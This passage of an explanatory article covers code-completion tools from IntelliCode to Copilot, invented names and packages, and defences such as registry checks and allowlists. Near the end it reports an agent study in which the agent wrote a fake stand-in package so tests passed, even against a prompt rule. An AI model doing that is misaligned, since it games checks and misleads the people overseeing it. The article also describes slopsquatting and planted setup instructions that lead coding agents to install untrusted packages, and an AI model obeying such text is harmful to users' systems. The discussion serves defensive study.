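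The main reason, according to Svyatkovskiy and colleagues, is that choosing from a short list of valid names is easier than choosing from a long list of mostly irrelevant ones. A fixed vocabulary also has to be large to be useful, and it takes up memory that the model could have used to process the context. They add that scoring a whole vocabulary is slower. In their measurements, this was true of the large models, which took 7.2 milliseconds with a whole vocabulary and 5.6 with a short list, but the small models took about the same time either way. These timings leave out the static analysis, which an editor does anyway.

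A fixed vocabulary also cannot contain names that did not exist when the model was trained. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues tested the models on three libraries kept out of the training data. They scored each model by the average of 1 divided by the right name's position, so first place counts 1 and second place 0.5. On `jax`, a library for numerical computing, the fixed-vocabulary model scored 0.09 and the best static model 0.54. Randomly ordering the static candidates scored 0.25. Random order also beat the fixed-vocabulary model on the other two libraries, though only narrowly on one.

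All this depends on the quality of the static analysis. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues warn that an analyser's shortcuts can cause it to miss valid options, and that their conclusions do not hold if the analysis is unsound or wrong. When the right name is missing from S(c), the model cannot suggest it. A model with a fixed vocabulary can still guess in code that the analyser cannot process. The test favoured static analysis because it included only places where Visual Studio's Python tools would have offered a list.

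Static analysis also makes training harder, because someone has to get the analyser working on thousands of projects with all their libraries. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a model to pick the right name from among randomly chosen wrong ones. Its recall at five was 85.5 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for the same design trained on real candidate lists.

Microsoft put a compressed 50-megabyte version of the model into Visual Studio and VS Code, where its recall at five was about 70 percent, compared with about 90 percent in the offline test. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues suggest that recall fell because the code people write at work differs from open-source code, and half-written code differs from the finished files on GitHub. The gap may also be partly due to their splitting the data by file, which meant the model could train on one file of a project and be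 tested on another.

### What the new order costs

With an alphabetical list, `withdraw` is always the third member of `Account`, and a programmer can learn to pick it without reading. A learned order removes this predictability. Microsoft's *Upgrading from IntelliCode custom team completions models to deep learning* (2023) describes how the model in Visual Studio 2022 updates its ranking according to the programmer's recent edits. The tool may still be deterministic if the editing history counts as input, but hardly anyone remembers that history well enough to predict what will come first. IntelliSense for C# had already lost some of this predictability before IntelliCode because it moved recently chosen members up the list, but a programmer could at least state that rule.

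The programmer also can no longer tell why the list is in its current order. IntelliCode adds a star and a few words to a recommended member's pop-up description to show that it is recommended. Microsoft describes the basis for its recommendations only in general terms, as the practices of thousands of highly rated GitHub projects. The Markov chain could in principle have provided a specific reason, such as "22 percent of programmers did this next." The neural model has only h, W and E(s), which are long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret. When a member is missing from the list, the programmer can look for a wrong include path, but there is no similar setting to check when the wrong member comes first.

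The most serious loss is that the list can now recommend a choice that is valid but wrong. Suppose the training data contains more withdrawals than deposits, and the model gives `withdraw` a score of 2 and `deposit` a score of 1. The list now opens with a starred `withdraw`, at a probability of 0.67, in a function meant to deposit money, and the type checker accepts it. The probability estimates what programmers tend to write in similar places, and the formula doesn't account for what should happen to the balance.

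IntelliCode's stars recommend names, so a programmer in a hurry may follow a star that marks the wrong one. An alphabetical list can also have the wrong name at the top, but nobody takes alphabetical order for advice. It is hard to tell from Microsoft's figures how often programmers follow a wrong star. The offline tests counted a suggestion as right if it matched the code in the project, even if that code had a bug, and for privacy reasons Svyatkovskiy and colleagues could not see the code around completions in live use.

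### The end of IntelliCode in VS Code

According to Real Python's *Visual Studio IntelliCode*, Microsoft deprecated all four of its IntelliCode extensions for VS Code on 12 November 2025 and recommended GitHub Copilot instead. The main extension had more than 60 million downloads. heise online's *VS Code deactivates IntelliCode in favor of the paid Copilot* explains that IntelliCode was free and unlimited because its model ran on the programmer's computer, whereas the free version of Copilot was limited to 2,000 suggestions. DevClass' *VS Code update brings agent overload, TypeScript 7 preview* gives the limit as 2,000 a month and suggests that Microsoft may have wanted to sell subscriptions.

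Microsoft could remove IntelliCode without losing any valid names from the static list, because IntelliCode had only sorted the candidates. VS Code gets the list from language servers, separate programs that analyse code and give the editor information about names, types and errors, and these continued to work free of charge.

IntelliCode is still available in Visual Studio. Microsoft's *IntelliCode* says that most installations include it by default, and lists C#, C++, XAML, JavaScript, TypeScript and Visual Basic as the languages with starred suggestions. Python is no longer among them, although Microsoft had developed both Pythia and the 2020 models on Python code. Microsoft's product page, *Visual Studio IntelliCode* (2025), still advertised the Python features for VS Code in December, a month after their deprecation.

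In Visual Studio, IntelliSense and Copilot can both have suggestions at the same time. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that users had found it distracting to see both at once. The editor now shows the IntelliSense list first and holds back Copilot's suggestion until the programmer has chosen a name or closed the list.

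## GitHub Copilot: code written token by token

After accepting a starred `deposit`, the programmer still has to type the brackets, the argument and the semicolon. Microsoft's next tool wrote those too. In *IntelliCode Compose*, Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020) describe a language model that suggests up to a whole line at once, including variables, arguments and punctuation. They trained it on 1.2 billion lines of Python, C#, JavaScript and TypeScript from GitHub.

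IntelliCode's 2020 ranking models chose from names supplied by static analysis, but IntelliCode Compose received no such list. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues didn't use syntax trees because the trees slow the tool down and because, in most languages, a correct tree requires complete code, while code in an editor is often unfinished. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so unfinished lines, which could stop the old Visual C++ parser, are its normal input.

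The team ran a parser over each suggestion together with the code before it. The parser accepted 93 percent of the Python suggestions, and roughly half of the failures the team inspected were statements that broke off too early. But a parser checks only grammar, so it would also accept `acct.getBalance()`.

GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, ran on a version of OpenAI's Codex model and could write whole functions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python and tested it on HumanEval, 164 small programming problems. The model received a function's first line and a description in English, and had to write the rest. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it produced at least one correct solution for 70.2 percent of the problems.

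"Right" here means that the code passed a set of tests, on average about eight per problem. To estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number m that passed, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k picked attempts fail. If 10 of the 200 attempts pass, pass@1 is 5 percent and pass@10 is 41 percent.

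An editor can't show 100 versions of a function, so it has to pick one, and it has no tests for a function the programmer has just begun. A variant of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7 percent of the problems with a single attempt. When Chen and colleagues generated 100 attempts and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent. Picking an attempt that passed the tests solved 77.5 percent. The model had often generated a correct function that ranking by probability failed to select.

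### Where the symbol table drops out

Copilot's models write code by repeating a short loop. After `acct.` in the function `payIn`, it runs like this:

1. The tool collects the text around the cursor and splits it into tokens.
2. The model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The decoder, the part of the program that chooses, picks one token.
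4. The tool adds that token to the text and returns to step 2, until it reaches a stopping point such as the end of the line.

The probability of a whole suggestion m₁ … m_N in context c is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(m₁ … m_N | c) = P(m₁ | c) × P(m₂ | c, m₁) × … × P(m_N | c, m₁ … m_N₋₁).

The model might give `deposit` a probability of 0.56 as the next token, `withdraw` 0.21, `get` 0.21 and `balance` 0.03. If the decoder picks `get`, the model might then give `Balance` a probability of 0.9, because such names usually continue that way. The invented name `getBalance` therefore has an overall probability of about 0.19.

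Nothing checks the symbol table between steps 2 and 3. In the 2020 ranking model, the softmax ran over S(c), the candidates from static analysis, so `getBalance` could not get any probability. Here it runs over the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens in the Python version of IntelliCode Compose, and every token gets some probability because an exponential is never zero. Once `get` is in the text, no member of `Account` fits (leaving aside inherited methods such as `getClass`), but ordinary decoding doesn't go back to change it. The compiler reports the error only after the programmer has accepted the suggestion.

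IntelliCode Compose builds names out of fragments, so it can write a name that wasn't in its training data, such as a method from a team's own code. For the same reason, it can also write the names of methods, and even whole libraries, that don't exist.

The model may also reproduce private text from its training data. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues show a competing tool, TabNine, suggesting part of a hash value unrelated to the open file. To prevent this, they replaced most numbers and strings in their own training data with placeholders.

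### What more context can do

Copilot's suggestions depend on the text supplied in step 1, so the obvious way to improve them is to supply better text. According to GitHub, Copilot originally drew its suggestions from the file being edited and other open files. If the programmer had not opened the file that declares `Account`, the model had to guess the class's methods from the way programmers usually write such classes.

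*Improving GitHub Copilot Completions in Visual Studio for C# Developers* (Dumont, 2024) describes a change that adds relevant C# types and methods to the context even when their files are closed. In Dumont's example, Copilot used to suggest the wrong method name, `GetVsixPaths`. With the right file in the context, it suggested the real one, `GetVsixPathFromVsmanFiles`.

A model would struggle to guess `GetVsixPathFromVsmanFiles` from general habits, but it can easily copy the name from a declaration a few hundred tokens earlier. The declaration is still only more input text. It changes the probabilities in step 2, but the softmax still runs over the whole vocabulary. If the declaration of `Account` lowers the probability of `getBalance` from 0.19 to 0.001, the model will still write it about once in every thousand completions at that point. Dumont accordingly says only that the change "helps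 reduce hallucinations".

The text in a prompt can also lack information the compiler needs. The C++ header from the Visual C++ example declares `freeze` between `#ifdef AUDIT` and `#endif`. A model given the header has the method's declaration, but unless someone adds the project's settings to the prompt, it has no information about whether this program defines `AUDIT`.

In 2023, Visual Studio connected the two kinds of completion more directly by making Copilot's suggestion change as the programmer moves through the IntelliSense list (Yim 2023, *Visual Studio’s IntelliSense list can now steer GitHub Copilot code completions*). Pressing Tab accepts the selected member, and pressing it again accepts Copilot's continuation.

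Once the programmer selects `deposit`, the line begins with a name that static analysis has found. Copilot can no longer call `getBalance` at that point, and a programmer who reads the list has already ruled out `withdraw`. But static analysis has not checked the text that the second Tab inserts, which may be `(x);` or `("ten");`.

### Repeatable output and repeated errors

A decoder can pick the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most likely one, which is known as greedy decoding. A setting called temperature, T, covers the range in between by dividing each score z before the softmax:

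P(s) = exp(z_s / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T).

For the tokens after `acct.`, this gives:

| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `deposit` | 3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.987 |
| `withdraw` | 2 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| `get` | 2 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| `balance` | 0 | 0.03 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

Programmers write greedy decoding as T = 0, where T is the temperature. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with 100 attempts. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps if tests can identify a correct one but mostly adds mistakes when there is only a single attempt.

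Greedy decoding usually isn't deterministic on a shared server, although in theory it should be. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0. The request was to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

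The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request, so the same request can get very slightly different scores in different batches. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied. The difference can then change which token is chosen, and the text that follows can change too.

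Thinking Machines found that a server's output varies because the number of other people using it changes the batch size, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel cores, which might finish in a different order each time, but a server that receives the same batch twice produces exactly the same output. The company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the best repeatable version took 42 seconds.

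Fixing the batch size may not make the output repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs, the chips that run the model, can also change the output. Copilot's input includes other open files, so opening another may alter a suggestion even if the programmer hasn't touched the code. Visual Studio also lets the programmer switch to a different completion model.

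All of this variation can be removed, with trade-offs, but that would not make the suggestions any more valid. Suppose the score of `get` in the table were 4 instead of 2. Greedy decoding would then write the invalid call to `get` on every run. Sampling at T = 1 would pick `get` about 66 percent of the time and `deposit`, the right method, about 24 percent, so a programmer who asked again might get the correct call. Repeatability does make an error easier to reproduce and report, which helps whoever has to fix the tool.

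### A million Python functions

In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured how often language models refer to something that doesn't exist, without running any code. They collected 100,000 Python functions from GitHub projects newer than the models' training data, removed each function's body, and had the models write a new one from the preceding part of the file. The models were four versions of CodeGen, an open model family of the time. At each temperature, each model wrote ten bodies per function, for a total of a million completions.

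Ding and colleagues then analysed each file twice, first without the model's code and then with it, to exclude errors that were already there. Python's parser checked the syntax, and the tool Pyflakes checked for problems such as undefined names.

Grammar was hardly a problem. About 7 to 9 percent of the completions didn't parse, but nearly all of these had run into the length limit of 256 tokens. Other grammatical errors affected only 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The most common error that Pyflakes found was an undefined name, followed by a variable that the code sets and never uses. Both became more frequent as the temperature rose, as the results for the model with 2 billion parameters (learned values) show:

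| Temperature | Undefined name | Unused variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 5.4% | 2.5% |

In one example, a model wrote `F.softmax(x)` in a file that did not define `F`. Many programs that use the PyTorch library define `F` as a short name for part of it.

Increasing model size barely reduced the rate of undefined names. The largest CodeGen model, about 45 times the size of the smallest, solved 32 percent of the HumanEval problems, while the smallest solved 13 percent. Their rates of undefined names were 4.3 and 4.5 percent, respectively. The largest model left fewer variables undefined but called more undefined functions. Some of those calls may have been harmless, since the model might have defined the functions later if it had been allowed to write more.

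When the file already contained an undefined name, the 2-billion-parameter model added another in 26 percent of its completions, nearly eight times its rate in files without one. A static list does not repeat errors from the surrounding code in this way.

These rates probably understate how often the models invented names. Pyflakes checks one file at a time and doesn't infer object types, so it would report `F` as undefined but accept `acct.getBalance()`. On the other hand, the models are now several generations old, and they were given only the code before the function.

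### Compile failures in 2026

Figures from more recent studies vary widely with the model and the task. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, asked 16 open models to write C programs for 699 tasks. The share of programs that compiled on the first attempt ranged from 2.9 percent for a tiny model to 92.0 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. When the researchers returned the compiler's error messages and allowed up to five attempts in total, Llama 3.3 reached 99.9 percent.

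The programs compiled more often but were not much better at their tasks. Kjellberg and colleagues found that the programs' similarity to known solutions barely changed for most models. They also checked the programs for three tasks by hand and found no significant difference in the number that were correct.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied why generated code fails on programming-contest problems in four languages. In C++, 57 percent of the compile errors came from a missing `#include`, and in Java and Rust the most common error was a type mismatch. Calls to a member that doesn't exist, such as `acct.getBalance()`, made up only 3 to 5 percent of the errors in each language. However, contest programs are short and self-contained, so they use few unfamiliar classes that a model could get wrong. The newest and largest model in the study, GPT-oss-120b,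 produced 102 compile errors in C++, compared with 347 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2,486 for an older 14-billion-parameter model.

Real projects are harder for models. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) had models write changes to open-source projects and lists failure to compile as a prominent problem. But a build can fail even when the model made no mistake. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal (2026) examined the compile failures of three small models that repaired C code and attributed about 64 percent of them to the test itself, most often because it compiled a piece of code without the rest of its project. Only about 18 percent came from malformed C.

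For stronger models, compile errors are no longer the main cause of failure, at least on self-contained problems. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had relatively few compile errors on competitive-programming tasks, and that wrong answers were the most common failure across all models. None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, whose code probably fails to compile even less often. As compile errors become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors resemble `acct.withdraw(x)`, which no type checker can catch.

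### From recognising a name to reviewing logic

A programmer who opens the list after `acct.` usually has a method in mind and only needs to recognise it. A language model may offer the whole function instead:

```java
void payIn(Account acct, int x) {
    if (acct.balance() >= x) {
        acct.deposit(x);
    }
}
```

The condition in `deposit` belongs in a withdrawal, even though every name exists and every type fits. A customer with 50 in the account can't deposit 100, and the function ignores the attempt without any message. A test that deposits 10 into the same account will pass. To notice the mistake, the programmer has to work out what each line does and compare it with what a bank should do, which may take longer than writing the one correct line.

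Programmers reject most of these tools' suggestions. In Microsoft's internal trial of IntelliCode Compose, they accepted 10 percent of the suggestions displayed. Ding and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which users discarded about 70 percent, and another 2022 study in which misleading suggestions caused some programmers to fail their tasks. Acceptance rates are weak evidence of quality because people often keep typing before they have read a suggestion, and because a bad suggestion, such as the `payIn` function above, can look acceptable at a glance.

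The editor gives programmers less help in reviewing a Copilot suggestion than in choosing from a completion list. IntelliSense can show a member's declaration before the programmer inserts it. In 2023, Yim advised Copilot users to accept a prediction in order to understand it, because syntax colouring and pop-up information about each name appeared only afterwards. In January, GitHub (2026) added colouring to suggestions before they were accepted, and let programmers click inside a suggestion to accept only the part before the cursor. In `payIn`, for example, they could keep the first line and write the rest themselves.

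Copilot can also notify the programmer when an accepted suggestion matches public code on GitHub, with a link to the matching projects and their licences, according to Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot Completions in Visual Studio?*. This helps with copyright but does not identify which declaration a name refers to. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 93 percent of those who answered called it at least somewhat important that AI tools cite sources.

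The same survey asked 14,304 people how far they trust the output of AI tools at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in 2026. The comparison is misleading because the two figures measure different things. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives the 2025 figure as 33 percent and describes it as the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, while the 87 percent includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work. The 2026 answers are more informative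 about what trust depends on, since almost half of the respondents said theirs depended on being able to check the result easily.

Suggestions are more likely to be easy to check in code that the programmer already knows. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in familiar areas, and only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. But 66 percent of AI users now work with coding agents, which can change many files at once and leave far more to review than a one-line suggestion at the cursor.

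## Invented packages and library functions

At its simplest, a symbol table shows whether a name exists. If Copilot writes `acct.getBalance()` in a Java program and has invented the method, the compiler rejects the line, and fixing it takes the programmer a minute or two.

The same mistake can do more harm when the name belongs to a package, a bundle of code published for others to use. Python programmers get packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. The command `pip install`, followed by a name, downloads whatever PyPI holds under that name and may run some of its code at once. If a language model made up the name and nobody has registered it, the command fails harmlessly. But anyone can register an unused name, and the command will then download their code.

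### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models invent packages and presented the results, *We Have a Package for You!*, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial models from OpenAI and 13 open models, such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

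The packages a program needs are hard to identify from its code alone, because a Python `import` line names a module, and the package that contains it may have a different name. For example, `import cv2` requires the package `opencv-python`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected names from install commands, which appeared in 7 percent of the output, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the task. They checked the Python names against a list of all PyPI packages and the JavaScript names against a list of all npm packages, both from January 2024.

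Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7 percent were missing from the package list for their language. The commercial models averaged 5.2 percent and the open models 21.7 percent. In Python, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.6 percent, and CodeLlama 7B the highest, 26 percent. The models invented 205,474 different names.

Few of the invented names were misspellings. Only 13 percent of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and almost half differed from every real name by six characters or more. About 9 percent were the names of real JavaScript packages. Most of the invented names (81 percent) each came from only one model.

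Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the model repeated the invented name in all ten reruns, and in 39 percent it never did. A name repeated every time is one of the model's most likely continuations, so greedy decoding won't remove it. In the main test, the open models listed packages at a near-zero temperature of 0.01. If the reruns used the same setting, the low temperature explains some of the repetition.

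The rates also depend on the counting method. Modules that come with Python aren't on PyPI, so a test that checks only PyPI wrongly counts them as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7 percent for eight models in Python, which would have been 32.3 percent without a correction for built-in modules.

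### Newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026:

| Model | Invented share of package names | Responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

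DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the strongest ones. The commercial models look barely better than those of 2024, but the comparison is rough. Churilov counted names only in install commands and `import` lines, while most names in the older study came from asking the models for a list. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them.

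An earlier version of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6 to 6.1 percent. Churilov lowered them after checking every name against the live registries. Most of the difference came from correct `import` lines where the module and package have different names.

Small models that run on a programmer's own computer vary more. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that they invented packages in up to 10 percent of cases for routine tasks and 40 to 73 percent for prompts designed to provoke this. No comparable figures cover the leading models of late 2026, or agents that look up a package before naming it.

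### When somebody registers the name

If a model repeatedly invents the same package name, an attacker can predict it, publish a malicious package under that name, and wait for programmers or coding agents to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word "slopsquatting" for this attack. Typosquatting, an older attack, relies on people mistyping the names of real packages.

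Invented package names can attract installs. 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies"), reports that Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered `react-codeshift` on npm in January 2026. Coding agents had kept writing this name, a blend of the real names `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`, although no such package existed. Within weeks, 237 GitHub projects had pulled in Eriksen's package.

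There is less evidence of actual attacks. In the company newsletter *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, Churchill (2026) describes an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose coding agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered. The engineer noticed that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install it.

Churilov provides the only systematic count of invented names that were later registered. About six months later, 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered, and one of those packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the other 24 registrations weren't necessarily attacks. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

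Of the invented names, 104 came from all five models, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of any of the models. Churilov had accidentally published the list of these shared names in April 2026, which made it possible to test whether publicity attracts registrations. About 1 percent of names were registered whether or not they were on the list, so publication had no visible effect. But the groups were small, and the test could have missed a rise to anything below about 10 percent.

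Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that coding assistants can also guess wrong about who owns a code repository or what an add-on is called. The wrong name may come from a person instead of a model. In August, researchers registered an unregistered package name that appeared in a website's instructions for AI agents, and in less than an hour a Fortune 500 company's agent had contacted their server (The News International, *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find*, 2026). The researchers found such references on 120 domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*.

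### Invented functions in real libraries

A model can also name a real package and then call a function that the package doesn't have. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested how many such errors static analysis can find in Python, using three benchmarks whose tasks require libraries (DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench). They counted missing packages, functions and parameters, as well as arguments of the wrong type.

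They report non-existent library features in 8.1 to 40 percent of responses, although their results for small models go as low as 5.4 percent. Most of the six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, were old by 2026, and only Qwen3 8B was fairly recent. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current assistants. The limits of static analysis should apply for longer, because they depend more on Python than on the model.

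Some of the "invented" features are merely out of date. Two of the examples, `tf.Session` and `sklearn.externals.joblib`, existed in earlier versions of TensorFlow and scikit-learn. A library's symbol table is valid for only one version, just as the entry for `freeze` in the C++ example was valid only for programs that defined `AUDIT`.

Pyright, a tool that infers types, flagged between 14 and 85 percent of the programs with such features, depending on the model and benchmark. Mypy, which relies more on written type annotations, flagged between 3 and 70 percent. But a tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. Miranda-Pena and colleagues therefore inspected about 200 cases per benchmark by hand and also judged how many a static tool could ever catch:

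| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Could be caught in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Much of what the tools miss comes from Python's type information. One program passes a list of pairs to `np.random.choice`, a function that picks random items:

```python
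np.random.choice(a=[(3, 3), (3, 4)], ...)
```

The function accepts only a one-dimensional list here, but its type annotation doesn't state the number of dimensions, so the checker doesn't report an error. In another example, the same calculation returns one kind of object when run on one column of a table and a different kind when run on two. A tool that doesn't follow the data through the program can't determine which methods the result has.

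Other cases are beyond any static tool because the task itself is unclear. BigCodeBench tasks sometimes mention a "Dataset" without saying what kind. If a model writes code for a pandas table but the test supplies a plain array of numbers, the program crashes as if the model had invented a feature. Unclear inputs or outputs accounted for 37 percent of the inspected cases in ODEX and 34 percent in BigCodeBench, but only 1 percent in DS-1000, whose prompts are longer. The lower ceiling for BigCodeBench thus reflects vague prompts as well as the limits of static analysis.

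### Detection without repair

Miranda-Pena and colleagues next asked OpenAI's o3-mini model to repair the faulty programs, with or without a report from a static tool. These are the results for GPT-4's programs on DS-1000:

| Repair | Runs without an error | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 47.7% |
| o3-mini with Pyright | 82.1% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini alone | 85.3% | 49.3% |

More programs ran, but few of the extra ones were correct, and the static tool didn't help. For GPT-4's programs repaired with Pyright, the share of remaining errors due to invented features fell from 8.1 to 2.4 percent on DS-1000, barely changed on BigCodeBench, and rose from 13.7 to 16.0 percent on ODEX. The share can rise without more inventions if o3-mini fixes other errors first. Miranda-Pena and colleagues conclude that detection and repair are separate problems.

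This makes sense because a static tool's message that `getBalance` doesn't exist rules out only one name, and the model repairing the code still has to guess the right one. A completion list would offer `balance`, `deposit` and `withdraw`.

They also tried to prevent the errors with constrained decoding, which blocked library calls as the model wrote them if they broke rules derived automatically from the libraries' documentation. On ODEX, this cut the share of Qwen3's responses with invented features from 6.0 to 4.4 percent, but its share of correct programs also fell, from 33.2 to 28.3 percent. Where the documentation was incomplete, the rules could block valid code. Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. In one task, a model had to draw a horizontal plot and gave the function `plt.stem` a parameter that doesn't exist. With the rules in place, it used only real parameters, but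 the plot still wasn't horizontal.

### Closed and open tables

Only people with permission to change a project can add names to it, so if `Account` has a `getBalance` method, someone on the team put it there. But according to Churilov, anyone with an email address can add a package to the public registries PyPI and npm, and neither reviews a newcomer's uploads.

A check for invented packages tests whether the suggested name is in the registry. The check correctly rejects a name that a model has invented at first, but accepts it once a stranger has registered it. An attacker would have to break into the project to fool the same check on `Account`.

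A package's existence in an open table doesn't prove that it is the right one either. Schipper's *Slopsquatting* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files and is told to install `tabula`. That package exists, but it formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The programmer needs `tabula-py`, so installing `tabula` is the same kind of mistake as calling `withdraw` to make a deposit.

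A closed table is reliable only if whoever can write to it is reliable, and coding agents can now write to it. If an agent creates a stand-in for a missing package, the stand-in passes any check that the name exists. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. With the model Qwen3.5 Plus in a system called SetupX, the agent wrote its own stand-in in all 16 runs, and the tests passed. After Matter added a rule against this to the prompt, the agent still did it in 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system with a direct rule and a clear way to report failure, it happened in none of 16 runs.

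### Lock files, allowlists and registry checks

Spracklen and colleagues reduced a DeepSeek model's rate of invented packages from 16.1 to 2.7 percent by retraining it on answers that contained only real packages. But the retrained model solved only 25 percent of the HumanEval coding problems, compared with 51 percent before. Adding the names of relevant packages to the prompt instead did not affect the model's coding ability, but it lowered the rate only to 12.2 percent.

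A registry check takes little effort and catches invented package names that nobody has registered, but it misses those that somebody has. Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as typical inventions, and all four were on PyPI. Raj and Sahu add a second test, which estimates from a package's name and registry record whether it is suspicious. The Softjourn engineer relied on similar clues. These clues are useful, but they can also make a legitimate package look suspicious in its first week, when it is new and has few users.

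A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. Later installations then get the same files, even if someone has since published a harmful new version. This protects packages the team has already chosen, but when an agent adds a new package, the lock file records it whether or not it is malicious.

An allowlist is a list of packages that an organisation has approved. It turns the open table into a closed one, so an invented name fails even if a stranger has registered it. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) blocked every package name outside a fixed list during generation and got no invented packages in install commands. The list could be a copy of the whole registry or a curated selection. A copy includes any malicious packages already in the registry. A curated list is safer, but programmers can't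 use a good package until someone has approved it, and Spracklen and colleagues point out that the list needs constant checking and updating.

A package can also be unsafe because of its source or version, even when its name is correct. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, planted faulty setup instructions in projects and asked coding agents to install what was needed. The agents nearly always corrected obvious misspellings, but most of them installed packages from untrusted sources without objecting. In one scenario, the same model caught the attack in all ten runs with one agent program but in only nine of 30 runs with other agent programs. Prompts that mentioned security helped only with the specific danger they named. An ordinary program that checked each package's name, source and version before any of its code ran stopped most of the attacks that the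 agents missed.

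## Suggestions that compile but are insecure

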